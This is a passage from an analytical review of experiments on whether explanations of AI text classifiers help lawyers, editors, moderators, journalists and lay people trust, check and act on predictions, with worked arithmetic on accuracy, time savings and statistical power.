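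The study by Mehrotra and colleagues did include people who saw no explanations. It was about predictive policing, in which a program forecasts where crimes are likely to happen. Twelve retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people chose which of several areas on a map the police should patrol. In each of eight rounds, they read investigation notes, made a choice, saw a simulated AI assistant's recommendation, and then made a final choice. Depending on their group, they saw an explanation in words, an explanation in pictures, both, or neither. The explanations used maps and coded facts, such as past crimes and the weather, so this wasn't text classification either.

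Officers who saw both words and pictures reported an average trust of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. But no kind of explanation improved any of the four measures of appropriate trust, for officers or for lay people. On average, the officers chose the right area in four of the eight rounds, as many as if they had always followed the assistant, which was right half the time. Lay people got three right. They rated the pictures, with or without words, as more useful than no explanation, but their trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

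Each group probably had only about three officers, so their trust ratings are weak evidence. The study's design also makes it less surprising that the explanations didn't improve decisions. Nobody can know for certain which area the police should have patrolled, so the researchers decided in advance which choices would count as correct. They then wrote the explanations for all eight rounds from one template. Premise 4 requires an explanation to contain something that distinguishes a right recommendation from a wrong one. Without that, even a careful officer can't use it to catch errors.

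The paper takes its title from one answer in the officers' study, "even explanations will not help in trusting fundamentally biased system". This answer expresses distrust of the system as a whole. Explaining why the assistant chose one area doesn't address the belief that police data are biased, so it would be strange to count a low rating from someone who holds that belief as a failure of the explanation.

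### Explanations that help people object

Lawyers may want an explanation for a reason that has little to do with trusting the prediction. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked nine experts in European data protection law to imagine they were a bank's in-house legal advisers. The bank used a program to accept or reject loan applications, based on a table of facts about each customer. The experts assessed explanations that the bank might send to a customer, and the researchers then held six interviews of about half an hour.

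Each expert saw SHAP scores for the whole program and two of three local explanations: SHAP scores for one customer, examples of similar customers whom the program would have accepted, and if-then rules. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers couldn't say that any one method complied with the law. The experts judged whether an explanation was lawful mainly by whether it would help customers exercise their rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

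When a bank wrongly rejects a customer, a good explanation by this standard lowers her trust in the decision because it shows her what to challenge. The bank might prefer an explanation that makes her accept the decision. State and colleagues discuss this conflict of interest. It also exists in court, where a party that benefits from a prediction has a reason to choose the explanation that makes the prediction look best. Lakkaraju and Bastani's results suggest that there may be several explanations to choose from.

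The experts saw explanations for one customer whom the program had rightly rejected and another whom it had wrongly rejected. Their answers differed so little between the two cases that the researchers combined them. An explanation's legal quality, as these experts judged it, was therefore no guide to whether the rejection was right. The study asked them to assess the explanations rather than find the error, so it doesn't show that lawyers can't recognise a bad decision.

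### Would anyone use an unexplained classifier?

The best argument for treating trust as a goal is that experts won't benefit from a classifier they refuse to use. Löfström and colleagues cite two reviews by Lacave and Díez, who argue that without explanations people would hesitate to accept a system's advice even when it was right, and couldn't reject it when it was wrong. They also cite Dzindolet and others, who found that people may stop using an automated aid once they realise it can make mistakes, even if it performs well overall, but were more willing to use it if they knew why it might go wrong. Parton and colleagues similarly consider it unacceptable in court for nobody to understand how a program arrived at its suggestion.

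The invented philologist got 74 letters right without the classifier, 82 with it, and 80 with both the classifier and highlighting. This argument therefore works for her if she would otherwise have ignored the classifier, because highlighting that persuaded her to use it would raise her score from 74 to 80.

Now suppose that a share $q$ of philologists would use the bare predictions and the rest would work alone, but that all of them would use the classifier with highlighting. Without highlighting, their average score would be

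$$82q + 74(1-q) = 74 + 8q,$$

which equals 80 when $q = 0.75$. The highlighting therefore improves the average only if fewer than three quarters of them would use the classifier without it. If the classifier were much less accurate than the philologists, persuading more of them to rely on it could easily make things worse.

None of these studies measured whether professionals later used a system in their work, so we don't know what $q$ would be in practice. Some results suggest it could be high. In the bar exam experiment, the two groups with less information still agreed with the model about 70% of the time. Lay people in the policing study didn't trust the assistant significantly less when it gave no explanation, and the SHAP scores in the A.I.A.Co. survey hardly affected some groups' confidence. But people in an experiment have the prediction in front of them and may feel obliged to consider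 it, while a judge can choose not to open the program. Historians' reluctance to adopt such tools also fits the argument, although it may have other causes, such as classifiers that don't answer the questions historians ask.

Even if experts need persuading, explanations aren't the only way to do it. The classifier's developers could show its accuracy on similar texts, next to the accuracy of experts working alone and of a trivial rule such as always predicting "violation". A philologist who learned that the classifier is more accurate than experts like her would have a good reason to use it, whatever she thought of the highlighting.

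## Speed and accuracy: experiments with lawyers, law students and journalists

A judge can become more confident in a prediction without making a better decision. Some experiments have therefore measured people's speed or accuracy instead of their opinions of an explanation. The results seem to conflict, since highlighting made no clear difference to one legal task but cut the time for another by almost a third.

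Only one of these legal experiments used highlights from a real text classifier. Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, trained a neural network to predict the outcomes of disputes over internet domain names. They coloured the words of each case by the network's attention weights and tested the highlighting on 61 people. It did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of the participants' decisions. The paper's abstract doesn't give the participants' occupations, so this isn't necessarily evidence about lawyers.

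The explanation itself may have been at fault. Namazov and colleagues tested attention weights on human rights cases and found that the weights did no better than random scores on two measures of faithfulness. If the coloured words weren't the ones that influenced the network's output, we can learn little from the experiment about what a more faithful explanation would do.

### Checking summaries at a legal publisher

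Attention weights had much better results at Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal information. Its editors, who are trained lawyers, summarise the allegations in new court cases. A neural network now drafts these summaries, and the editors check each draft against the original complaint, which can be 10 to 100 pages long.

In *Towards Explainable AI*, Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021) tested whether highlighting the complaint would speed up this work. The network writes a summary word by word, and at each step it gives every word of the complaint an attention weight. The researchers averaged these weights and showed them as shades of blue. They also tried "source highlights", where a separate program marked the sentences worded most like the summary. Neither kind of highlight explained a text classifier, because the network wrote summaries rather than assigning classes.

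Only two editors took part in this pilot study. Each checked 11 summaries with attention highlights and 11 without. Three weeks later, each checked 11 more with source highlights and another 11 without. The table shows the median time per case in seconds.

| | Attention highlights | No highlights, same round | Source highlights | No highlights, same round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor 1 | 73 | 132 | 117 | 72 |
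| Editor 2 | 84 | 171 | 130 | 128 |
| Both | 83 | 148 | 118 | 120 |

Attention highlights cut the time roughly in half for both editors. Practice can't explain this, because Editor 1 worked with the highlights first and Editor 2 worked without them first. But Editor 1 was just as fast three weeks later without highlights (72 seconds). Evidently something else, perhaps the particular cases, can change an editor's speed as much as the highlighting did.

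The researchers didn't measure the quality of the edited summaries or count the mistakes the editors caught. This matters because, in an earlier blind test, editors judged about 75% of the network's summaries publishable with minor edits, compared with 88% of those written by people.

The interviews suggest that highlighting could help editors catch errors but could also hide them. One editor described a summary that called an insurance case a car accident. The network had highlighted mostly the right passages, which helped the editor notice and correct the mistake. But an editor also felt confident that a complaint mentioned no injuries, because the highlighting would have picked them up. This was risky, because the researchers had trained the network on only the first 4,800 words of each complaint and gave every later word a score of zero. At about 280 words to a double-spaced page, the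 highlighting stopped around page 17, so an injury mentioned on page 30 would not have been highlighted, however important it was.

Both editors said they trusted the summaries when they had attention highlights but were neutral when they had source highlights. The pale blue spread across the text made them think the network's summary drew on the whole case. With source highlights, they felt they had to check the highlighting as well as the summary. Norkute and colleagues think this difference in trust is probably one reason the editors worked faster with attention highlights. If so, the editors saved time partly by checking less.

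### Finding facts in a complaint

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) used the same network in a larger experiment with 206 students from nine US law schools. Each student read three complaints, one about racial discrimination at work, one about fraud in a company and one about debt collection. They answered 20 multiple-choice questions, such as which state a company had a licence to do business in. They also said whether each plaintiff should win and why.

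The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group had no help, another saw a one-sentence summary generated by the network, another saw attention highlights, and the last saw both. Students with highlights alone took 941 seconds on average, 29.7% less than the 1,338 seconds taken by those without help. The summary alone saved no time. Students with both saved less time than those with highlights alone, although the evidence for that difference was weaker.

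The faster students didn't do noticeably worse work. Average accuracy on the questions was between 85.4% and 87.7% in all four groups. The highlighting also made no significant difference to how the students rated the plaintiffs' cases, how much they wrote, or whether they scrolled to the end of the complaint.

This result is promising for highlighting as a reading aid more than as an explanation. The fastest students never saw the summary, so the highlights had nothing to explain. Students who saw both could use the highlights to check where the summary came from, as an explanation should allow, but they gained less.

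It is also unclear how the highlighting saved time. Students with highlights were no more likely than the others to be right on the questions whose answers were highlighted, and they chose each wrong answer about as often, which suggests that the highlighting didn't save time simply by marking the answers.

In *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023) also tracked the students' scrolling with a program that recorded every second which lines were on the screen. Students with highlights divided their time among the parts of each complaint in almost the same proportions as students without them. In the complaint about company fraud, the students with highlights also moved from beginning to end at a steadier pace.

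It therefore seems unlikely that students read only the dark blue passages. That would be reassuring for lawyers, who have a duty to consider the whole document. But a screen shows many lines at once, so a student could jump from one coloured phrase to the next without scrolling differently. This paper also compares only students who had the summary, with and without highlights, so it doesn't show how the fastest group read. The two papers describe the same 206 students, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

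There are other reasons to be somewhat cautious about the 30%. Nielsen and colleagues planned their other analyses in advance, but not the comparisons of total time, which they label "post hoc". The students worked unsupervised on their own computers, and three took more than an hour. Such long times can distort an average, but the difference was also significant in a test based on ranks, which very slow students affect much less. Two of the paper's four authors work for Thomson Reuters, although ETH Zurich paid for the experiment and a contract protected the researchers' freedom to publish.

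### Why finding is easier to help than judging

The results for domain names and complaints can both be right because the tasks are different. A student looking up where a company has its licence will recognise the answer when she sees it, but someone deciding a dispute may have every relevant passage and still not know who should win. Highlighting can shorten her search, but it helps her judge the prediction only if the highlighted words show whether it is right.

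Let $s$ be the share of working time that someone spends looking for passages, and $r$ the share of that search time that highlighting removes. If the highlighting changes nothing else, the total saving is

$$\text{saving} = s \times r.$$

Suppose a lawyer spends 60% of her time on a task searching, and highlighting halves her search time. She finishes the task in 30% less time. If she spends only 10% of her time searching and the rest weighing what she has found, the same highlighting saves 5%, which an experiment could easily miss. The highlighting doesn't give her a better reason to accept or reject a prediction in either case.

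Finishing faster also doesn't show that anyone caught an error. An editor could save the most time by approving every summary without opening the complaint. With highlighting, the invented Petrarch philologist finished in half the time but let more wrong predictions through.

Nielsen and colleagues started with a set of 100 complaints and chose three from the 58 whose summaries two lawyers had both judged ready to publish, so the law students had no bad summaries to catch. This was a sensible way to study good assistance, but we can't infer from the students' steady accuracy what happens when the assistance is wrong.

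### Moderators who decide in 18 seconds

Some professionals, such as social media moderators, have almost nothing to search through. They decide whether a short post breaks the platform's rules, and experienced moderators know those rules by heart. If explanations mainly help people find information, they should save experienced moderators little time.

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested explanations with 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts, of which 800 had no explanation, 800 came with the general rule the post had supposedly broken, and 800 had tags on the offending words. For example, if a post compared immigrants to parasites, the tags marked "immigrants" as the target and the comparison as dehumanising.

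The moderators took about 18 seconds per post. Tags made them 1.34 seconds (7.4%) faster on average, while the general rule made no difference. At that rate, a moderator working for eight hours could review roughly 125 more posts. Nine moderators became significantly faster with tags, 13 showed no significant change and three became slower. Those three had all started with the tagged posts, when they were still getting used to the material.

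The moderators' own accounts fit these results. 80% said they looked at the general rules only when in doubt and 12% said they ignored them, while 60% said they used the tags consistently. People who already know a rule gain nothing from rereading it, but tags show them how it applies to the post on the screen. The same may be true of lawyers, for whom the text of Article 6 would be a poor explanation of a prediction about a fair trial.

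This experiment provides better evidence about errors than the one with law students, because Calabrese and colleagues deliberately included wrong explanations. In each condition, 10% of the posts were harmless, but the explanations presented them as violations. Another 10% broke the rules but came with the wrong explanation. The moderators' accuracy didn't change significantly on either kind of post. Each condition included 2,000 judgements of harmless posts, so a large increase in errors would probably have been visible.

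The accuracy scores are hard to interpret, though. Without explanations, individual moderators scored between 73% and 92%, but anyone who called every post a violation would have scored 90%. Experienced moderators are unlikely to be less accurate than this trivial rule. The answers counted as correct came from a dataset labelled by crowdworkers, and the moderators probably disagreed with some of those labels because they apply their own platform's policy.

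Apart from the deliberately wrong ones, the tags came from people's annotations in the dataset, and none came from a classifier either. Calabrese and colleagues didn't use a program because they wanted to know what good explanations could do, and the best program available scored only about 0.53 on F1 for this kind of explanation. Moderators might learn to ignore tags that were so often wrong, or lose time puzzling over them.

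### Experts and novices with the same help

Experiments with lay people will overstate how useful explanations are to experts if experts need less help than novices. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues compared the two groups directly in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (2024). They asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to judge how truthful eight news articles were, first alone and then with the rating of a simulated AI, which was right about six of the eight.

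One group saw only the AI's rating, another also saw highlights and a measure of the article's readability, and a third saw the rating with a short written explanation. The researchers added the highlights by hand and took the written explanations from human sources, so here too the explanations didn't come from a real classifier.

With the AI's help, the crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.82. The journalists' accuracy rose from 0.88 to 0.89, which could easily be chance. These averages include the people who saw no explanation, so they show the overall effect of the AI's help.

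Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations helped crowdworkers most, because crowdworkers who had them were no longer significantly less accurate than journalists. This comparison is weak evidence, since the gap also fell just short of significance among people who saw only the AI's rating (p = 0.06). The group with written explanations included just ten journalists, so a real difference could easily have failed to reach significance.

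Unlike most explanations of a text classifier, the written explanations could also include facts from outside the article, as a fact-checking website does. Crowdworkers may therefore have learned the answer from those facts rather than learning when to trust the AI.

None of the three versions improved the journalists' accuracy, but the journalists rated the highlights and the written explanations as significantly more useful than the AI's rating alone.

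#### How selective an expert has to be

The journalists were better than the AI, which makes it harder for them to gain from its advice. Let $h$ be a person's accuracy alone and $a$ the AI's accuracy. If she adopts the AI's answer on a share $q$ of the articles, chosen at random, her new accuracy is on average

$$(1-q)\,h + q\,a.$$

If a journalist with $h = 0.88$ follows an AI with $a = 0.75$ on a random fifth of the articles, her accuracy falls to 0.854. To gain anything, she has to follow it mainly on the few articles she would have got wrong herself. A crowdworker with $h = 0.73$ can gain up to two percentage points by following the AI at random.

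The crowdworkers reached 0.82, but following the AI at random could never have taken them above 0.75. So they must have been somewhat selective about when to follow it, or corrected some of their own mistakes when they looked at the article again.

Both groups agreed with the AI less on the two articles it had labelled wrongly, and the journalists agreed with it much less than the crowdworkers did. The researchers had chosen one clearly true article and one clearly fake one so that these errors would be easy to spot. The journalists might be less likely to reject a wrong label on a more ambiguous article.

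#### Quiz players

In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) found a similar contrast between experts and novices in Quizbowl, a quiz in which the question appears one word at a time. Players can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. They earn ten points for the first correct answer and lose five for a wrong one.

The players had help from a program that worked much like a text classifier. It found the stored document most similar to the question and answered with that document's label. It could show three kinds of explanation: a list of its top ten guesses with scores, extracts from the documents that supported the best guess, and highlighting of the important words. The program was linear, so the researchers could take these explanations directly from its calculations, and faithfulness was less of a concern than usual.

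Quiz enthusiasts knew enough to overrule the program confidently when it was wrong. Novices from a crowdwork site trusted it too much. They played more aggressively with its help but were worse than the enthusiasts at telling good suggestions from misleading ones. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong interruption loses 5, so someone who interrupts with a guess that has a 30% chance of being right can expect $10 \times 0.3 - 5 \times 0.7 = -0.5$ points.

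Both groups had the same kinds of explanation, so the difference came from the players themselves. This fits the argument by Chen and colleagues that an explanation helps people recognise a wrong answer only if they know something about the task. The result is encouraging for experts, but quiz enthusiasts often know the answer already, whereas a lawyer predicting a court's ruling or a philologist trying to identify the author of a letter has relevant knowledge but not the answer.

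Experts may also gain less from AI assistance in general. Nielsen and colleagues cite an experiment by Choi and Schwarcz in which large language models helped weaker students more than stronger ones on law exams, and may have made the best students do worse. That experiment tested the models' assistance as a whole rather than explanations.

### What samples of this size can miss

When a study finds no significant difference, the reason may be that there isn't one or that the sample was too small to reveal it. The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For two groups of $n$ people each, the difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

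$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. The table applies this formula to three of the experiments. The group sizes are approximate, and the row for Branting and colleagues assumes that they split their participants into two equal groups.

| Comparison | People per group | Difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
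| Branting and colleagues | 30 | 0.7 standard deviations |
| Nielsen and colleagues | 51 | 0.55 |
| Schmitt and colleagues, crowdworkers | 135 | 0.35 |
| Schmitt and colleagues, journalists | 9 | at least 1.3 |

Judging by the reported p-value of 0.01, the 30% time saving among law students was only about half a standard deviation, because some students worked much faster than others. With two groups of 30, Branting and colleagues would have had roughly an even chance of missing an effect of that size. So chance alone might explain why one experiment found a saving and the other didn't. (If each of the 61 people worked both with and without highlights, the experiment would have been more sensitive.)

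The claim that highlighting doesn't reduce quality depends on how large a loss would matter. In their equivalence test, Nielsen and colleagues counted the groups as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation. On their 20 questions, that is about seven percentage points, or more than one question. The students got about 13% of the answers wrong, so an increase to almost 20% could still have counted as "no change". The measured averages differed by much less than seven points, but a law firm might well care about a drop of two points, and the researchers would have needed about 730 students in each group to detect one reliably.

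Nielsen and colleagues also report that the help didn't make students overconfident. Only 68 students, about 17 per group, rated how well they had done. Their average ratings ranged from 3.5 out of 5 without help to 4.1 with both highlights and summary. With so few students, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about one point, so this result doesn't rule out overconfidence.

Even the formula is optimistic for the journalists, because it is less accurate for very small groups. They made 216 judgements, so the improvement from 0.88 to 0.89 is about two more correct answers. The data are compatible with explanations helping journalists moderately, having no effect or doing some harm.

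Repeated measurements can partly make up for a small number of people. Each moderator judged hundreds of posts with and without tags, so Calabrese and colleagues could compare people with themselves and detect a saving of just over a second. The two legal editors also worked under every condition. Their 44 timings in the first round are good evidence that those two editors worked faster with attention highlights, but timing them on more cases would not show how much editors differ from one another.

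### Can law students stand in for lawyers?

Practising lawyers are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers often study law students instead. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge two earlier studies in which law students and judges behaved differently when deciding cases. But they argue that looking up facts leaves less room for personal judgement, and that junior lawyers and clerks do much of this work anyway.

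That is a reasonable argument for the 30% saving. The students were clearly not equivalent to lay people, since the researchers had first piloted the task on crowdworkers, who got too many answers wrong for the pilot to be useful. The students' year of study made no apparent difference, but this is only weak evidence that more legal experience wouldn't either. Almost half of them were in their first year, and the difference in experience between a first-year and a third-year student is small compared with a decade of practice.

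The argument is weaker when the task is to judge predictions. A lawyer who evaluates a predicted violation needs to know which facts usually decide such cases, and students have had little time to learn this. If the pattern among journalists and quiz players also holds in law, experienced lawyers would be better than students at rejecting wrong predictions and would gain less from help with cases they already find easy. An experiment on students could then exaggerate the benefit of explanations and the risk of overreliance.

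Working conditions differ too. The students had no deadline and received $20 however quickly or accurately they worked. They seem to have taken as long as they needed to find the answers, so highlighting saved them time. Nielsen and colleagues expect that under strong time pressure highlighting would improve accuracy instead, because readers would find more of the answers before time ran out. A busy lawyer might also use the saved time to take on another case rather than check the prediction more carefully.

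## Wrong predictions: whether explanations help people catch them

A lawyer can check a classifier's predictions less carefully without harm as long as they are right. An explanation helps her catch a wrong prediction only if the explanation looks different from that of a right one (premise 4) and she acts on the difference (premise 5). Her overall accuracy is a poor test of whether explanations help her catch errors, because it can rise while she catches fewer of them.

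Suppose a classifier sorts 100 documents into two classes and gets 85 right. Without explanations, an expert accepts 90% of the right predictions and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Because there are only two classes, she gets the right answer whenever she overrules a wrong prediction. The table shows her results, averaged over many such batches.

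| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions overruled | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 76.5 of 85 | 7.5 of 15 | 84 |
| With explanations | 80.75 of 85 | 4.5 of 15 | 85.25 |

With the explanations, she catches three fewer of the classifier's errors but also overrules fewer of its correct predictions, so she gets 1.25 more answers right overall.

Suppose she would get 80 right by herself. Complementary performance means that she and the classifier together do better than either does alone, so she needs to beat the classifier's 85. She falls short when she sees only the predictions, and just passes 85 when she also sees explanations. So even complementary performance doesn't prove that explanations helped her catch errors.

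The same change in behaviour could also have made her less accurate. If the classifier is right a share $a$ of the time, and she accepts a share $r$ of its right predictions and $w$ of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w).$$

Here the explanations add 0.05 to $r$ and 0.20 to $w$, which changes her accuracy by $0.05a - 0.20(1-a)$. Her accuracy improves only if $a$ is above 0.8. With a classifier that is right three quarters of the time, about as accurate as the one Namazov and colleagues used on human rights cases, her accuracy would fall from 80% to 78.75%.

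Accepting a wrong prediction can be a reasonable decision. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure, she should accept the AI's answer, even if it turns out to be wrong. They would judge her by whether she follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right. But if she always follows the AI because it is better on average, she can never be more accurate than it is. To do better, she needs some sign of which predictions to doubt.

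### Three experiments with lay people

The best-known experiments on whether highlighting helps people catch wrong predictions date from 2018 to 2020. They tested crowdworkers with the text classifiers of the time.

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A linear classifier got 87% of these reviews right. In each version of the test, 80 people judged 20 reviews each. Some saw only the review, some also saw the classifier's prediction, and some saw both, with the ten most heavily weighted words in shades of blue.

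When a classifier is that much better than its users, they can improve simply by agreeing with it more often. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) ruled this out in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* by choosing many Wikipedia comments that their classifier got wrong. Participants guessed what share of other people would call each comment toxic, in four bands from "less than a quarter" to "more than three quarters". The highlighting was unusually faithful because one network selected the words to highlight and a second made its prediction from those words alone.

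Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which leaves more room for each to correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the US law-school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

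| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with prediction | Person with prediction and highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87% | 61.9% | 72.5% |
| Toxic comments | 54.4% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | 88% |

Highlighting improved accuracy only on the hotel reviews, where the classifier was far better than the people. Even there, people who saw the highlighting could hardly distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. They followed 78.7% of all predictions and got 72.5% of their answers right. Since the classifier was right 87% of the time, these published averages imply that people accepted about 79% of its right predictions and 74% of its wrong ones. Highlighting random words also made people follow the classifier significantly more often, though not as often as the real highlighting did.

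On the toxic comments, people agreed with the classifier about 53% of the time whether or not they saw highlighting, although the classifier was wrong about most of the comments. With highlighting, they took 10 seconds per comment instead of 12. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in accuracy of about five percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Still, it suggests that faithful highlighting (premise 1) can save effort without helping people catch errors.

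The results for beer reviews and law-school questions look most like the example of the 100 documents. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out. Even when one of the researchers chose the highlighted passages by hand, people's accuracy on reviews didn't improve significantly.

Book reviews were the exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw highlighting were about five points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could judge these particular reviews correctly on their own. Participants learned after every review whether they had answered correctly, so they may have noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and become more careful. A 2025 re-analysis, described in the first section, also linked explanations to better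 performance when people got this kind of feedback. But participants got the same feedback on beer reviews, where highlighting didn't help them catch errors.

On the hotel reviews, people with highlighting still did worse than the classifier alone, which fits the average result of the 2024 meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. The beer reviews don't fit that result, but people there had already improved when they saw the classifier's prediction and confidence without highlighting.

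None of these participants were experts. Premise 3 requires readers to judge whether a highlighted word is a good sign of a fake review, and people who do no better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't do that. The quiz enthusiasts described in the previous section were much better than novices at overruling a wrong program. These experiments show that highlighting doesn't expose errors by itself, but it might help a knowledgeable reader more.

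### Reasons written in words

The explanations for the law-school questions were short written arguments. Bansal and colleagues condensed them from a preparation book when the AI's answer was right, and wrote equally clear ones themselves when it was wrong. Of the explanations in the three experiments, these are the most like the written reasons that today's language models give. The arguments made people more likely to accept wrong answers, as highlighting did.

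*BiasX* (2023) tested a different kind of written explanation, which spells out the stereotype that a social media post implies. Some of its more than 450 participants saw no explanation, and others saw only which group the post targeted. The rest saw the implied stereotype, written either by experts or by GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. *BiasX* found that these explanations helped people recognise subtly toxic posts.

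One likely reason is that the explanation is about the post rather than the program. A moderator told that a joke portrays immigrants as criminals can check whether it does. But when GPT-3.5 missed a veiled stereotype, its explanation could be unhelpful or even make moderation worse.

GPT-3.5 is out of date, and newer models probably miss fewer stereotypes. But more fluent reasons may make errors harder to see, as the advocates' high ratings of GPT-4o mini's arguments about Indian appeals suggested. That 2026 study didn't test how often professionals correctly overrule a language model with and without its written reasons, which is what lawyers now most need to know.

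### Checking an answer instead of finding it

According to Fok and Weld, the important question is whether an explanation makes an answer easier to check than to find. They compare a useful explanation, such as a path drawn through a maze, to a certificate in computer science, which is a proposed solution that anyone can check quickly even if the problem takes a long time to solve.

Suppose it takes an expert $s$ minutes to do a task from scratch and $v$ minutes to check the classifier's answer with the help of an explanation. The answer is right a share $p$ of the time, and she does the task herself whenever her check shows that it is wrong. The explanation then saves her time if

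$$v + (1-p)s < s, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad v < ps.$$

Highlighting rarely lets a reader check a classifier's answer, because the answer can be wrong even when the highlighted words are good evidence for it. In an example from Fok and Weld, the classifier highlights sincere praise for a film's special effects, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. The answer can also be right when the highlighted words are poor evidence, and a careful reader could then reject it. Even if she rejects only the evidence, she still has to do the whole task herself.

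#### A lease, a judgment and a letter

Suppose a program predicts that a 60-page lease lets the tenant transfer it without the landlord's consent, and highlights the clause that allows this. A lawyer would need 40 minutes to read the lease but only two to read the clause. If the program is right 85% of the time, and she reads the whole lease only when the clause doesn't support the prediction, she spends an average of $2 + 0.15 \times 40 = 8$ minutes instead of 40.

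This is almost ideal for verification, but another clause may limit the highlighted one, so she also has to follow any cross-references. If the program predicts that the lease contains no such clause, it has no line to highlight, and she would have to read all 60 pages to be sure. Mazes have the same problem, because one blocked path doesn't prove that every other path is blocked.

A predicted judgment is harder to check. If the classifier predicts a violation and highlights "four years" of detention without a hearing, a human rights lawyer can confirm within a minute that this fact is in the text and matters legally. But she can't tell from that passage whether another fact outweighs it. To find out, she might need to spend 35 minutes on the statement of facts, when assessing it from scratch would take her 40. Checking first would take an average of $35 + 0.15 \times 40 = 41$ minutes, one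 minute more than ignoring the classifier.

Fok and Weld discuss a similar difficulty in a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. Seeing a path to one exit isn't enough, so they expect people would need to see the shortest path to each. Similarly, a lawyer may need the best argument for each outcome before she can compare them. Even then, she would only have a better forecast, since the court hasn't decided yet and the judges may disagree with her.

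The philologist is worse off, because she can't confirm an attribution from highlighted letter sequences. A single line could disprove an attribution to Dante, for example by mentioning an event after his death in 1321. But counting short letter sequences wouldn't identify such a line, so the classifier's explanation can't help her find it.

### Faults that show up over many cases

The main objection to the verification argument is that people may learn from explanations over time. Even if no single explanation shows that a prediction is wrong, an expert who reads fifty might notice a fault in the classifier and watch for it afterwards. Fok and Weld largely accept this. They limit their argument to individual decisions and say that explanations may be better suited to debugging and auditing a classifier.

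The arithmetic supports the objection. If a classifier relies on a bad cue in 10% of its predictions, someone who reads one explanation has a 10% chance of seeing the cue. Someone who reads 30 has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once and a 59% chance of seeing it at least three times, which might be enough to make her suspect a pattern. These figures assume that the explanations are faithful and that she would recognise the cue as bad.

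Explanations have helped experts find faults in some models. The word "pdf" exposed a fault in the classifier of early English ballads. In a medical case that Bansal and colleagues cite, a global explanation showed that a model treated a history of asthma as *lowering* a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, and doctors could see that this correlation was misleading. In both cases the explanation covered the model's general behaviour, and the experts knew enough to recognise that the cue made no sense.

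Wrong predictions are harder to catch when the cues behind them are less absurd. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied SHAP to a classifier of toxic comments and inspected its mistakes. The classifier sometimes wrongly labelled a comment toxic because of one negative word or political term that wasn't abusive in context. One example was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses".

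A few insulting words also largely determined the predictions for correctly labelled comments. A moderator who had seen several of these errors and began to distrust predictions based on one strong word would therefore catch some errors but also reject some correct predictions. She would have to read the comment to see whether the word is an insult, and for a short comment that is the whole task. The researchers didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone moderate.

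A cue that seems odd may also be good evidence. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) studied words that predict the opposite sentiment in a review from the one people expect, perhaps partly because of phrases such as "no problems". Without further help, participants judged the direction correctly half the time, no better than guessing. Only a quarter both got it right and agreed that the classifier should use the word as strong evidence.

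Most of the tools that explained how the word predicted sentiment improved these judgements significantly. People who saw concrete examples or typical patterns of use were also more likely to describe realistic situations in which the cue made sense. This supports the objection, because it shows that people can learn something general about a classifier that they couldn't learn from a single score. But the study measured understanding, not whether people later rejected more wrong predictions.

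Auditing could therefore help experts even where verification is impossible. A philologist who finds that a classifier relies on an editor's spelling can discount all its predictions for texts from that edition, including the one she cares about. To find this out, she will usually have to read many explanations, and she needs texts whose authors she already knows.

### How lawyers check what a program gives them

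Lawyers who use AI already have ways of checking it. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 legal professionals who averaged 16.5 years in the profession. The interviews covered tools for reading and drafting documents, so they aren't direct evidence about text classifiers.

Several checking habits fit the verification argument, and none requires insight into how the program works. Some participants tested a new tool with questions whose answers they already knew, or compared its output with their earlier work. One wanted every answer to link to the exact passage it came from. Another asked tools for their sources but got inconsistent results on different platforms.

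Some participants read an AI summary before the document, while others read the document first and used the AI to confirm their understanding. One gave the AI only the passages she had already identified as problematic and compared its findings with her own. Another used AI to double-check finished work because it seemed unbiased, which assumes that the AI's own output does not need checking.

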